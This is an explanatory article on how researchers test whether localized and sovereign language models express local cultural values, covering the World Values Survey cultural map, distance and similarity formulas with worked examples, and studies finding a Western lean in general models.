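# Do Localized Language Models Express Local Cultural Values? Methods and Findings

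## Localized models, expressed values and the survey data

A localized language model is a large language model that its developers have trained or adapted for one country, region or language community. Governments, universities and companies in Asia, Europe and the Middle East now build such models, partly to serve languages that the big American systems handle less well and to depend less on foreign suppliers. Many also say that a locally built model will express local values. Researchers test this claim by asking the model the same questions that survey organisations ask people and comparing the answers.

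Some developers say outright that their models reflect local values. HUMAIN (2025), a company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, advertised its Arabic model ALLAM 34B as "Fluent in Islamic Culture, Values and Heritage" when it launched a chat app based on the model. Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council said in *Industry, government and academia gathered to witness the release* (2023) that its Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine (TAIDE) would "integrate local language, values, customs, and other elements". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips for such projects, has told governments that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history".

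India's government promised less when it launched the Chariot-1 models in November 2026. Its statement, which *India's AI leap* reports at length, refers to the country's "technological, linguistic and societal requirements" but does not mention values. A poor result on a values survey would therefore count much less against the Indian promise than against the Saudi and Taiwanese ones.

### Which models count as localized

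Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) cite Huang's remark in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*. They searched academic papers and found no universally accepted definition of a "sovereign" model. They then based a working definition on how governments and companies use the term in policy reports, industry memos and interviews. The definition has three criteria. First, domestic companies or institutions must develop the model, typically with public money or in line with a national AI plan. Second, the developers must source or curate the training data locally, so that it reflects the country's languages, culture and values. Third, the model must be presented, openly or by implication, as a national alternative to the dominant English-centred systems.

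The last criterion separates a national or sovereign model from a merely localized one. A Hindi model that a research group builds for Hindi speakers is localized whether or not anybody presents it as India's alternative to GPT. The data criterion describes what the developers intend. A team can curate Thai text to convey Thai values and still produce a model whose answers resemble those of Americans, so meeting the definition does not show that a model expresses local values.

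The criteria are also rather broad. HyperClovaX and Exaone, which Korean companies trained mainly on Korean text, clearly meet them, but Chae and colleagues also include Mistral's large model from France and Alibaba's Qwen2 from China. For Mistral, they cite the company's statements about European sovereignty, its tests in French, German and Spanish, and its name, which comes from a wind in southern France. This is decent evidence of how the company presents itself but weak evidence of where its data came from. Models like these come from particular countries, but their makers sell them worldwide, so comparing Qwen with GPT is different from testing a model made for Thai speakers.

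How a developer makes a localized model matters as much as where. Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. A developer can do all of the pretraining in its own country, without starting from an existing model. Chariot-1 is a recent example. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reported its launch, and the official statement describes "pre-training from scratch in India".

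It is far cheaper to start from somebody else's model. In continued pretraining, the developer takes a finished foreign model and trains it further on next-word prediction, using a large amount of local text. Taiwan's TAIDE was built this way, and its base model has changed as Meta, the American developer of the open Llama models, has released new ones. The council described TAIDE's first version as a further development of the original LLaMA. The next versions built on Llama 2, according to NCHC's *TAIDE has achieved success in one year* (2024), and the one that Taipei Times (2024) described as "embedded with Taiwanese cultural values" started from Llama 3.

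Fine-tuning, a still lighter method, trains the foreign model on a much smaller collection of example requests and good answers. This mainly changes how the model responds and adds little to the text it has learned from. Sarvam-M, an Indian model for Hindi and nine other Indian languages, is a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model, and Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) tested the two side by side in *Fluent but Foreign*. Many teams do continued pretraining and fine-tuning one after the other, so the line between them is blurred. Chae and colleagues still count derived models such as Typhoon-Llama3 from Thailand and Nordic-Llama3 from Sweden as sovereign, because their makers built them to fill a national or linguistic gap.

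Derived models make it easier to measure how local training changes the values a model expresses. The foreign base model is usually available, so researchers can ask both models the same questions and compare their answers. Chariot-1 has no base model, so this comparison isn't possible.

### The World Values Survey and the cultural map

Most of this research measures models against the World Values Survey (WVS), a network of researchers whose national teams have interviewed people about religion, family, politics and morality since 1981, in waves a few years apart. The questionnaire has about 250 questions, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey*, and interviewers ask them face to face. For an earlier wave, the International Household Survey Network's catalogue lists a requirement of at least 1,200 completed interviews in most countries, with samples representative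 of everyone aged 18 or over in private households, whatever their citizenship or language. In South Korea, for instance, Gallup Korea aimed to interview 1,200 adults for the WVS across the whole country except Jeju Island, which has under 1% of the population.

Most studies of language models use wave 7 of the World Values Survey (WVS), which covers 2017 to 2022. According to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*, the wave closed only in April 2024, with late data from India (collected in 2023) and Uzbekistan. The European Values Study shares a core set of questions with the WVS, and researchers can merge the two into the Integrated Values Surveys (IVS), which hold 466 national surveys from 118 countries and territories between 1981 and 2022.

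Two political scientists, Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, reduced the survey's hundreds of questions to a cultural map based on only ten items. The items are listed here as Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) asked them of five GPT models in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*.

| Item | What the respondent answers |
|---|---|
| Happiness | From 1 (very happy) to 4 (not at all happy) |
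| Trust | Most people can be trusted, or one needs to be very careful |
| Respect for authority | More of it would be good, would be bad, or "don't mind" |
| Petitions | Has signed one, might sign one, or never would |
| God | Importance in one's life, from 1 to 10 |
| Homosexuality | From 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable) |
| Abortion | The same ten-point scale |
| National pride | From 1 (very proud) to 4 (not at all proud) |
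| Aims for the country | First and second choice among order, more say in government, fighting rising prices and free speech |
| Qualities in children | Up to five from a list of eleven, such as independence, obedience and religious faith |

To draw the map, Tao and colleagues put all the answers on a common scale and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted sums of the items that capture most of the differences between respondents. They kept the two sums that capture the most, so each respondent has two scores. A country's position on the map is the average of its respondents' scores.

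The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes it as a measure of how important religious doctrine is in a society. People at the secular end also put less weight on authority and the traditional family, and accept divorce and abortion more readily. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values. People at the survival end give priority to economic and physical security, while those at the self-expression end care more about personal autonomy, the environment and tolerance of minorities.

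India is in the bottom left corner, with traditional and survival values. For the other corners, doc.surf's *world values survey*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, lists Russia with secular and survival values, the Nordic countries with secular and self-expression values, and most of Latin America with traditional and self-expression values.

A language model can answer the same ten questions and be placed on the map using the same weights, as though it were a country. The analogy is loose because a model has no nationality to be proud of and has never signed a petition, so Tao and colleagues told it that it was "an average human being" before asking the questions. They also warn that although people's answers to such surveys correlate with their behavior, the same cannot be assumed of a model. A review passage in *Faithful or evasive?* adds that a scale psychologists developed for humans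 may not measure the same thing in a machine. The safe term is therefore "expressed values", meaning the positions stated in a model's answers, without any claim about what the model holds inwardly.

Two other instruments are also common. The Global Attitudes Survey, run by the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, covers more topical issues, such as military rule or the danger from Iran. A dataset called GlobalOpinionQA uses it to show the full distribution of answers in each country. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede devised a questionnaire that scores national cultures on several dimensions, including how people cope with inequality and uncertainty and how closely individuals are tied to their group.

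### What a national average leaves out

All these instruments can make "Indian values" look like one thing. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that the cultural map and Hofstede's dimensions are reductive because they treat nations as homogeneous, but defend both as a starting framework for early work. The Pew figures they reproduce show disagreement within India that a single national score would hide. Asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern, 53% of Indian respondents called it very or somewhat good, 28% called it bad, and 19% refused to answer. In the United States, 63% called it "very bad". The two countries clearly differ, but no single answer from a model would represent all Indian respondents.

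The map has a similar weakness. It is a fair summary of how countries differ but a poor guide to any one citizen. Its two axes account for only 39% of the variation among individual respondents in Tao and colleagues' data. According to an older description of the map at KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, they account for more than 70% of the variation between countries. The figures come from different analyses, but a gap in this direction is expected because averaging by country removes much of the variation among individuals.

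The age of the survey data is another problem. Tao and colleagues used surveys from 2005 to 2022 and averaged the results for countries that took part more than once, so a single point on their map can combine answers given more than a decade apart. According to the WVS, populations drift toward the upper right of the map as they grow richer and better educated. If so, part of the distance between a recent model and a fast-changing country may exist because the country has moved since the interviews. Newer data are coming. Wave 8 of the WVS began in January 2024 and should run through 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*, and the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* gives December 2025 as the start of its new fieldwork.

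Tao and colleagues also had to drop Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan because the survey data lacked valid answers to at least one of the ten items. This is a serious loss for testing Arabic models, as Egypt is the most populous Arab country. HUMAIN says it built its app for more than 400 million Arabic speakers and 2 billion Muslims, but no survey provides average answers for that whole audience. A researcher who tests ALLAM against Saudi respondents can therefore make a claim about only part of it.

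### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Suppose that a researcher has a localized model, its answers, and a usable survey of the people it is meant for. "Does it express local values?" can still mean several things:

1. Do its answers differ from those of a general model, that is, one not built for any particular region?
2. Do they differ from those of its own base model?
3. Have they moved toward the answers of the local population?
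4. Are they closer to that population than to others?

The first two concern a shift, meaning any measurable change in expressed values, regardless of direction. The other two concern cultural alignment, meaning how closely a model's answers match those of a named population.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. It uses the survey question about the importance of God, answered on a scale from 1 to 10. People in country A, the home country, answer 8 on average, and people in country B answer 3. A well-known general model answers 5. Three developers in country A each release a localized model.

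| | Base model's answer | Localized model's answer | Differs from the general model (5)? | Differs from its base? | Moved toward country A (8)? | Closer to A than to B (3)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 4 | 2 | Yes | Yes | No: the gap grew from 4 to 6 | No: 6 from A, 1 from B |
| Model Y | 4 | 5 | No | Yes | Yes: the gap shrank from 4 to 3 | No: 3 from A, 2 from B |
| Model Z | 8 | 7 | Yes | Yes | No: the gap grew from 0 to 1 | Yes: 1 from A, 4 from B |

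Model X's answers differ from those of the leading foreign system, but they are further from the answers of people in country A than the foreign system's are. Model Y improved on its base model but still answers more like a citizen of B. A researcher who compared it only with the general model would have seen no difference. Model Z comes closest to the values of its home country, but that is because of its base model, and local training made the match slightly worse.

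A shift is also by far the easiest of these to find, because two models rarely give identical answers. The same model may answer differently when a researcher rewords the question, so a difference means little unless it is larger than this ordinary variation.

Whether a model counts as aligned depends on the comparison. Agarwal and colleagues use the distance between India and the United States on the cultural map as their threshold. If an Indian model is further from India than the United States is, an average American would represent Indian values better than the model does. This is a sensible minimum, but a lenient one. Countries A and B are 5 points apart, so Model Y, at 3 points from A, would pass even though it is nearer to B. The choice of comparison countries also matters. A model for Taiwan might answer more like the Taiwanese than like Americans but be closest to Japan, and a comparison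 of only Taiwan and the United States would not show this.

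## How a model's answers are scored against a population's

Researchers first have the model answer the questionnaire that was given to the population. They decide how to word each question, how often to ask it and what counts as an answer. They then choose a formula for comparing the model's answers with the population's, and this choice can greatly change how close the same answers look.

### From a survey item to an answer

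When researchers survey a model, the prompt must include everything a WVS interviewer would explain. Tao and colleagues ask how important God is in "your life", explain that 10 means very important and 1 not at all important, and add, "You can only respond with a score number based on the scale provided".

In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) left out survey questions about income, health and personal experience, which models would probably refuse to answer. He also made the remaining wording less personal, for example by changing "your life" to "human life", and ended up with 143 prompts. The rewording gets more answers, but a question about human life in general differs slightly from the one the survey's respondents answered.

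Translation adds to the problem. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, put 63 survey items to ten models in eleven languages. One item in the English WVS is "having casual sex". In the paper's back-translations, the official German version refers to sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version to sex outside a formal (marital) relationship. People who answered the survey in different languages were therefore also rating somewhat different things.

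Next, the researcher has to get the model to choose an answer. Chat models often reply that an AI has no opinions, so Rigouts Terryn and Bulté opened most of their prompts by telling the model that they knew this and it need not say so. They closed every prompt by asking for a reply in the form "my answer is X". They recorded a range as its midpoint and a refusal as a missing value. Agarwal and colleagues added an instruction not to abstain when they asked the ten cultural-map questions, because they could place a model on the map only if it gave a valid answer to all ten.

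In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) avoided the forced choice by asking the model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write down their replies. A second model then labelled each reply as for, against or neither. The score is the share of replies labelled for, leaving out those labelled neither, so seven for, one against and two neither gives 7/8, or 0.875. The second model's labels matched the researchers' own for 91% of the 200 statements they checked by hand.

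One answer per question is rarely enough, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At temperature 0, the model almost always picks the most likely word. Tao and colleagues used temperature 0 and, instead of repeating the same prompt, worded each question ten ways. Agarwal and colleagues used ten wordings of each map question and repeated each wording ten times, for 100 answers per question. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté ran every prompt twelve times, ten of them at temperature 1, and collected 332,640 answers in all.

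Models may also favour an option because of its place in the list. Agarwal and colleagues therefore showed the options for each multiple-choice question in every possible order, up to a limit of 24 (the number of ways to order four options), and averaged the results.

Finally, the researcher has to turn the output into numbers. The obvious way is to read the text and count how often the model picks each option. The alternative is to look at the scores from which the model picks its next word. If lᵢ is the raw score for option i, the probability of that option among the valid ones is

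pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

This gives a full distribution without sampling, but it needs access to the raw scores, so Agarwal and colleagues could not use it on GPT-4o. By contrast, JEV, a model released in September 2026, never writes text and returns only a probability for each option. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, turned its probabilities into one expected answer per question, E = Σ k·pₖ, where k is the number of the option. An expected answer can hide how spread out the probabilities are. A model that puts half its probability on 1 and half on 5 has the same expected answer, 3, as one that always answers 3.

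However it is obtained, the distribution describes a single model's answers. A 98% probability for "very bad" means the model would nearly always give that answer, which is different from 98 out of 100 people giving it. Libovický treats each run of the questionnaire as comparable to one human respondent. Most distribution measures need a similarly generous assumption.

There is no standard formula for comparing a model's answers with a population's. Libovický's table of 25 earlier studies lists eight methods, even if normalized variants count as the same.

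### Distance on the cultural map

To place a model on the cultural map, Tao and colleagues first standardize its answers. For each item j they subtract the human mean from the model's answer rⱼ and divide by the human standard deviation:

zⱼ = (rⱼ − meanⱼ) / sdⱼ

They then add up the ten standardized answers twice, using the two sets of weights that the principal component analysis found in the human data:

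PC1 = Σ aⱼzⱼ and PC2 = Σ bⱼzⱼ

Two more formulas, which come from the WVS Association's instructions, convert these sums to the scale of the published map:

x = 1.81·PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61·PC2 − 0.01

Here x is the position on the map's horizontal axis and y the position on its vertical one. The distance between the model and a country is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between their points:

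d = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²)

Among the distances that Tao and colleagues report for models given no nationality, the smallest is 0.20 and the largest 5.14.

A model can be close to a population on the map even when their ten answers differ. National pride and the importance of God both count toward the traditional end of the vertical axis, so a model whose answers are less religious than Indians' but show more national pride can get the same vertical position as India. The weights also reflect which opinions go together among human respondents, and the formula produces a position even if the model's answers don't follow that pattern.

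The scores also depend on the human data used for the analysis. Tao and colleagues ran the analysis on individual respondents. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, ran it on the average answers of 88 countries but kept the same two conversion formulas. Country averages vary much less than individual answers, so an unusual answer is more standard deviations from the mean in their version and can place a model further out. The two sets of coordinates look similar, but a distance of 2 may not mean the same thing in both.

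### Similarity of answer distributions

The map uses one number per item. Agarwal and colleagues' other test of values, based on GlobalOpinionQA, compares the whole distribution of answers, using the Jensen–Shannon distance. Let pᵢ be the share of one population that chooses option i, qᵢ the share of the other, and mᵢ the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

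The distance is its square root, and the similarity is

Sim = 1 − √JSD

With base-2 logarithms this runs from 0, when the two populations have no answer in common, to 1, when their distributions are identical.

For each question, Agarwal and colleagues calculate how similar the model is to India and to the United States, and take the difference. They call it the Cultural Alignment Differential:

CAD = Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, US)

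A positive CAD means that the model is closer to Indian opinion, and a negative one that it is closer to American opinion. But if Indians and Americans nearly agree on a question, no model can be much closer to one than to the other. The normalized version therefore divides by the distance between the two countries:

normalized CAD = CAD / (1 − Sim(India, US))

This always lies between −1 and +1. The Jensen–Shannon distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so the model's distances to the two countries can't differ by more than the distance between the countries. Dividing by a tiny distance would still give erratic results, so Agarwal and colleagues kept only the 94 questions on which Sim(India, US) is at most 0.6.

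### The military-rule question, worked through

For the question about military rule, one of the 94, Agarwal and colleagues report the following answers from the two populations and the Indian model Sarvam-M.

| Answer | India | United States | Sarvam-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 19% | <1% | <1% |
| Very bad | 17% | 63% | 98% |
| Somewhat bad | 11% | 19% | 1% |
| Somewhat good | 23% | 13% | <1% |
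| Very good | 30% | 4% | <1% |

If each "<1%" is counted as 0.5% and each column is rescaled to 100%, the divergence between India and the United States is 0.282. Subtracting its square root, 0.531, from 1 gives a similarity of 0.47. The same steps give 0.24 for the model and India and 0.60 for the model and the United States, so CAD is 0.24 − 0.60 = −0.36. Dividing by 0.531 gives a normalized CAD of −0.67, which is two-thirds of the way to the American extreme. This question is unusually lopsided, since the same model averages about −0.22 over all 94 questions.

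Here a refusal counts as a fifth answer. This is defensible because declining to judge military rule may itself reflect an opinion. But a model told to choose an answer can hardly match the 19% of Indians who refused. The alternative is to drop refusals and rescale the shares of the other four answers. The table gives both versions, calculated before rounding.

| | Sim(India, US) | Sim(model, India) | Sim(model, US) | CAD | Normalized CAD |
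|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal counts as an answer | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.60 | −0.36 | −0.67 |
| Refusals dropped | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.60 | −0.33 | −0.71 |

Dropping refusals makes the model's tilt toward American opinion smaller in absolute terms but larger as a share of the maximum possible tilt. The tilt shrinks because the model is closer to India once the Indians who refused to answer are no longer counted. The maximum shrinks by a greater proportion, because India and the United States also move closer together. The model leans toward American opinion whether or not refusals are dropped, but on a question where its similarities to the two countries were nearly equal, the treatment of refusals could determine which country it appears closer to.

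The base of the logarithm has a similar effect. Natural logarithms shrink every distance by about 17%, which changes CAD from −0.36 to −0.30. The normalized version doesn't change, because its numerator and denominator shrink equally. Natural logarithms would also change which questions pass the 0.6 limit. With natural logarithms and no refusals, the similarity between India and the United States on military rule would be 0.61, and the question would drop out of the test.

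CAD doesn't measure how closely a model matches either country. Sarvam-M is closer to the Americans, but its 98% is still far from their 63%, and no real population agrees that strongly. A CAD of zero can mean that a model is equally close to both countries or equally far from both. An average of zero over many questions may also hide strong tilts in opposite directions that cancel out.

The Jensen–Shannon distance also ignores the order of the options. If everyone in one country answers "very bad" and everyone in another answers "somewhat bad", their similarity is 0, as it would be if the second country had answered "very good". The Wasserstein distance, which two of the studies in Libovický's table use, avoids this by measuring how far along the scale one country's answers would have to move to match the other's.

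Dropping the distribution altogether is worse. Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, reduce each country to its most common answer on each question and compare it with the model's answer. With aⱼ for the country's answer and rⱼ for the model's, the score is

S = (1 − √Σ(aⱼ − rⱼ)² / maximum distance) × 100

On the military-rule question alone, India's single answer would be "very good", which 30% of its respondents chose, and the United States' would be "very bad". A model that answers "very bad" would score 100 for the United States and 0 for India, although 28% of Indians also think military rule is bad.

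### Comparing patterns of answers

People use rating scales differently. Some choose 9s and 10s freely while others rarely go above 7, and a researcher may not want to treat this as a difference in values. One remedy is to standardize each respondent's ratings before averaging them. If x_ij is respondent i's rating of item j, the standardized rating is

z_ij = (x_ij − the respondent's own mean) / the respondent's own standard deviation

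Averaging these over a country's respondents gives it a profile u, with one number per item. The model gets a profile v in the same way, and the cosine similarity between the two is

cos(u, v) = Σ uⱼvⱼ / (√Σuⱼ² · √Σvⱼ²)

The cosine between two profiles is 1 if they have the same shape, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposites. Each respondent's standardized ratings sum to zero, so the profiles do too, and the cosine therefore equals the Pearson correlation across items.

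Standardizing removes real differences of opinion as well as differences in rating habits. Suppose a person rates how justifiable divorce, abortion and homosexuality are as 9, 6 and 3, and a model answers 6, 5 and 4. Both sets of ratings become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and the cosine is a perfect 1, even though the person considers divorce nearly always justifiable and the model rates it near the middle of the scale. This is a serious drawback when scoring language models, because Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that all ten models they tested gave fairly neutral answers on most topics. Standardizing stretches the small differences among such answers so that they look like firm opinions. If a model gives every topic the same rating, its standard deviation is 0 and it has no profile.

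Rystrøm and colleagues correlate shares of opinion instead of ratings. For each WVS topic they calculate the proportion of a population in favour, using the survey's demographic weights, and do the same for the people whom the model imagined. They then rank the topics from most to least favoured in both lists and compute the Spearman correlation. With n topics, no ties, and dⱼ for the difference between topic j's two ranks, it is

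ρ = 1 − 6Σdⱼ² / (n(n² − 1))

This measure also doesn't capture absolute levels of agreement. According to the same authors, about 8% of Danes oppose abortion, compared with close to 40% of Americans, but a model could give either figure and still rank abortion correctly among Danish priorities. All the pairs of countries that Rystrøm and colleagues studied correlate positively, most of them at between 0.7 and 0.95 (Pearson), so a high correlation with Denmark may show only that the model follows opinions common to most of these countries.

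A researcher can also take a single item, ask the model to answer it as a person from each country in turn, and correlate its answers with the national averages. This tests whether the model gives higher answers for the countries that score higher. But the correlation could be perfect even if the model's answers ranged only from 5.0 to 5.4 while the real averages ranged from 2 to 9.

Regression goes a step further and asks what makes alignment go up or down. Rystrøm and colleagues took the correlation scores of several families of models in four languages and fitted, in simplified form,

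alignment = model's own baseline + b₁·(self-consistency) + b₂·(ability in the language) + error

In the equation, b₁ varies by language, and b₂ varies by language and model family. The equation includes self-consistency, meaning how well a model's repeated answers agree, because steadier answers can raise the alignment score without being any more Danish or Dutch. The coefficient b₂ then estimates whether models that are better at Danish are also closer to Danish opinion. It does not measure how close they are, so the slope can be steep even if every model in the sample is far from Danish opinion.

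### Distances between countries as a yardstick

None of these scores means much alone. For example, Libovický reports a mean squared difference of 0.059 between Llama 3 and the American public when he had the model reason before answering and sampled its answers. This measure puts all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and averages the squared gaps between the model's answers and the national mean. That figure alone doesn't show whether the difference is large.

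He therefore calculated the same figure for pairs of countries. The United States and Britain are 0.009 apart, pairs of Western countries at most 0.024, and Germany and Iran 0.069. So Llama 3 is further from Americans than any Western country in the comparison is, but closer to them than Germans are to Iranians. Agarwal and colleagues' India–US threshold on the cultural map is a similar yardstick.

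The result of this comparison also depends on the measure. Libovický scored the same answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is related to the Jensen–Shannon divergence and also compares whole distributions. The largest value between two countries was 0.44, while Llama 3's distance from the United States was 1.47. Llama 3's answers are within the human range on average, but their distribution over the options is unlike that of any of the countries. Across all his set-ups, the two measures correlate at only 0.47, so a ranking of models by one may not hold for the other.

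A version of Mistral's 7B model passed both tests, at 0.022 and 0.26. Libovický then looked at how answers to different questions are related. In human data, people who want a stronger role for religion may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. He calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, across respondents for each country and across runs for each model, and measured the distance between the resulting tables. Countries were 0.64 to 0.95 apart. Mistral was 1.62 from the United States, and its answers were more strongly correlated than people's. Some of this gap may be due to sample size, since he recommends dozens of runs per model while the national samples have between 1,200 and 3,036 people. But a model can match a country's average on each question and still give combinations of answers that few people there would give.

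Human data can also indicate the highest agreement to expect from a model. When Rystrøm and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples from the WVS respondents, the correlations between the samples' rankings of topics ranged from 0.66 to 0.84, so it would be unreasonable to expect much higher correlations from a model.

### Hofstede's unknown constants

Hofstede's questionnaire poses a problem that no choice of distance can solve. Its 2013 version has 24 questions with five-point answers, and four of them go into each of the six dimensions. If m₁ to m₄ are a group's average answers to these four and w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights, the index has the form

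index = w₁(m₁ − m₂) + w₂(m₃ − m₄) + C

The researcher chooses the constant C, for instance to keep the scores between 0 and 100. *LLMs and Cultural Values* points out that the constants behind the published country scores are unreported, so absolute scores can't be compared.

Suppose a model's answers give a score of 10 before the constant C is added, and a country's published score is 60. With C = 0 the model is 50 points from the country, and with C = 50 it matches perfectly. The distance is not identified, in the statistical sense that the data are compatible with any value. If a study reports that a model is 12 points from Japan on individualism, that figure depends partly on the study's choice of C.

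Differences between two profiles escape the problem if both contain the same constant, because it cancels out. Asseri and Asseri made use of this with JEV. They had it answer as twelve Saudi personas and twelve matching American ones, and subtracted the American scores from the Saudi scores on each dimension. They then compared the resulting list of six differences, d, with the list of differences between the two countries' published scores, h, in two ways:

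share covered = (d · h) / |h|²

discrepancy = |d − h| / |h|

In English the share was 87%, but the share counts only movement in the direction of the published difference. The discrepancy, which counts errors in every direction, was 62%. Part of it comes from long-term orientation, where JEV's Saudi personas scored 33 points below its American ones, although the published Saudi score is 10 points higher than the American one. The method also assumes that the published Saudi and American scores contain the same constant, which may not hold because they come from different respondents, periods and versions of the survey.

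Comparing rank orders is the more cautious alternative. Masoud and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against the United States, China and Arab countries. As Asseri and Asseri describe the test, it asks whether the model puts the countries in the same order on each dimension as the published scores do. Adding a constant to every score leaves the order unchanged. Kendall's τ measures the agreement:

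τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

The drawback is that τ ignores the size of the differences between countries. With three countries there are only three pairs, so τ can take just four values, and a model that ordered the countries at random would get a perfect score on a dimension one time in six. With two countries, τ is either +1 or −1. JEV's English answers put Saudi Arabia and the United States in the published order on four of the six dimensions, which gives an average τ of 0.33. One of the two errors is on masculinity, where the published scores differ by only 2 points. It lowers the average as much as an error on individualism would, where the scores differ by 66.

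Even a rank comparison assumes that the published order of countries holds for the questionnaire being used. Eriksson and Gerlach (2021) gave people in 57 countries three of the 2013 scales, including individualism and power distance. The country scores correlated only weakly with earlier scores for the same dimensions. A model that ranks countries differently from Hofstede may therefore be wrong about them, or it may be answering the 2013 questions much as people in those countries would.

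## The Western lean of general models

When a values questionnaire does not mention a country, general models tend to answer more like people in rich Western countries than like people elsewhere. Researchers often describe these Western populations as WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. Many developers of localized models start from a general model, so their local training has to overcome the Western lean.

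### The first three studies

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built GlobalOpinionQA from 2,203 Pew questions and 353 from wave 7 of the WVS. They asked one chat model all of these questions. The model was made by Anthropic, the American company they worked for. On average, its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

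They also tried country framing, which means asking the model to answer as someone from a named country would. Across the six countries tested, the answers generally moved closest to those of people in the named country, but some looked like caricatures. For example, about 31% of Russians say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model chose that answer 0.8% of the time with no country in the prompt and 73.9% of the time when it answered as a Russian.

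Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, used the WVS alone, with 262 variables and 94,278 respondents in 65 countries. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from a model they call only "GPT", so it is hard to tie their result to a particular version. The model's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, and the most distant countries included Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The further a country was from the United States on an existing measure of cultural distance, the less the model's answers correlated with that country's averages (r = −0.70, for the 49 countries with data).

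In the final version of their study, published in *PNAS Nexus* in September 2024, Tao and colleagues placed five successive GPT models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on the cultural map along with 107 countries and territories. When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o was closest to Finland (a distance of 0.20) and furthest from Jordan (4.10). GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden and GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands.

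They then repeated the questions for every country, telling the model that it had been born and lived there. The table shows the average distance between model and country before and after this framing. The counts in the last column follow from the percentages they report.

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country framing | Countries brought closer |
|---|---|---|---|
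| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 86 of 107 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 77 of 106 |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 83 of 107 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 87 of 107 |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 76 of 107 |

Without framing, GPT-4o was no closer to the world's countries on average than GPT-3 had been four years earlier. The later models responded better to framing, though unevenly. Framing cut GPT-4o's distance from Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36, but raised its distance from Finland from 0.20 to 2.43 and from Taiwan from 2.40 to 3.94. To show that local training helps, a Taiwanese model should therefore beat GPT-4o's unframed answers, because the framed ones are further from Taiwan and too easy to beat.

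### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, Qwen and BLOOM, an open model trained on text in 46 languages. The study ranked countries by how similar their World Values Survey answers were to each model's, then compared that ranking with one for each WEIRD dimension (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). All the correlations (Kendall's τ) were positive. The strongest were with political rights, the study's measure of "democratic", at 0.42 for GPT-3.5 and 0.30 for both BLOOM and Qwen. On the Western dimension, the correlation was 0.28 for GPT-3.5 and 0.11 for BLOOM.

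BLOOM's low scores may mean that multilingual text reduces the lean, but a model that answered partly at random might also show a weaker lean. The scores don't show which explanation is right. The study is also less current than its date suggests, because it tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models had already replaced.

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, tested much newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. They compared ten models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey, which interviewed people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They chose this survey partly because the WVS questions and published results are probably in the models' training data.

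They put 47 questions on values and opinions to each model in English, 20 times each, and took the most common answer. They then dropped the questions that some models had not answered. For each remaining question, the alignment between a respondent and a model is

A = 1 − |respondent's answer − model's answer| / number of options

Averaging this over the questions gives each respondent a score between 0 and 1 for each model. Relative to the overall average, respondents in Sweden scored highest and those in Bulgaria lowest. The gap between them was 0.09, a little under half a step on a five-option question. Scandinavian and central European countries generally scored high, and some Balkan and Baltic countries scored low.

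Better-educated and richer respondents also scored higher, and religious ones lower. The widest gap for any social characteristic, 0.051, separated Protestants from Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, but it was narrower than the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria.

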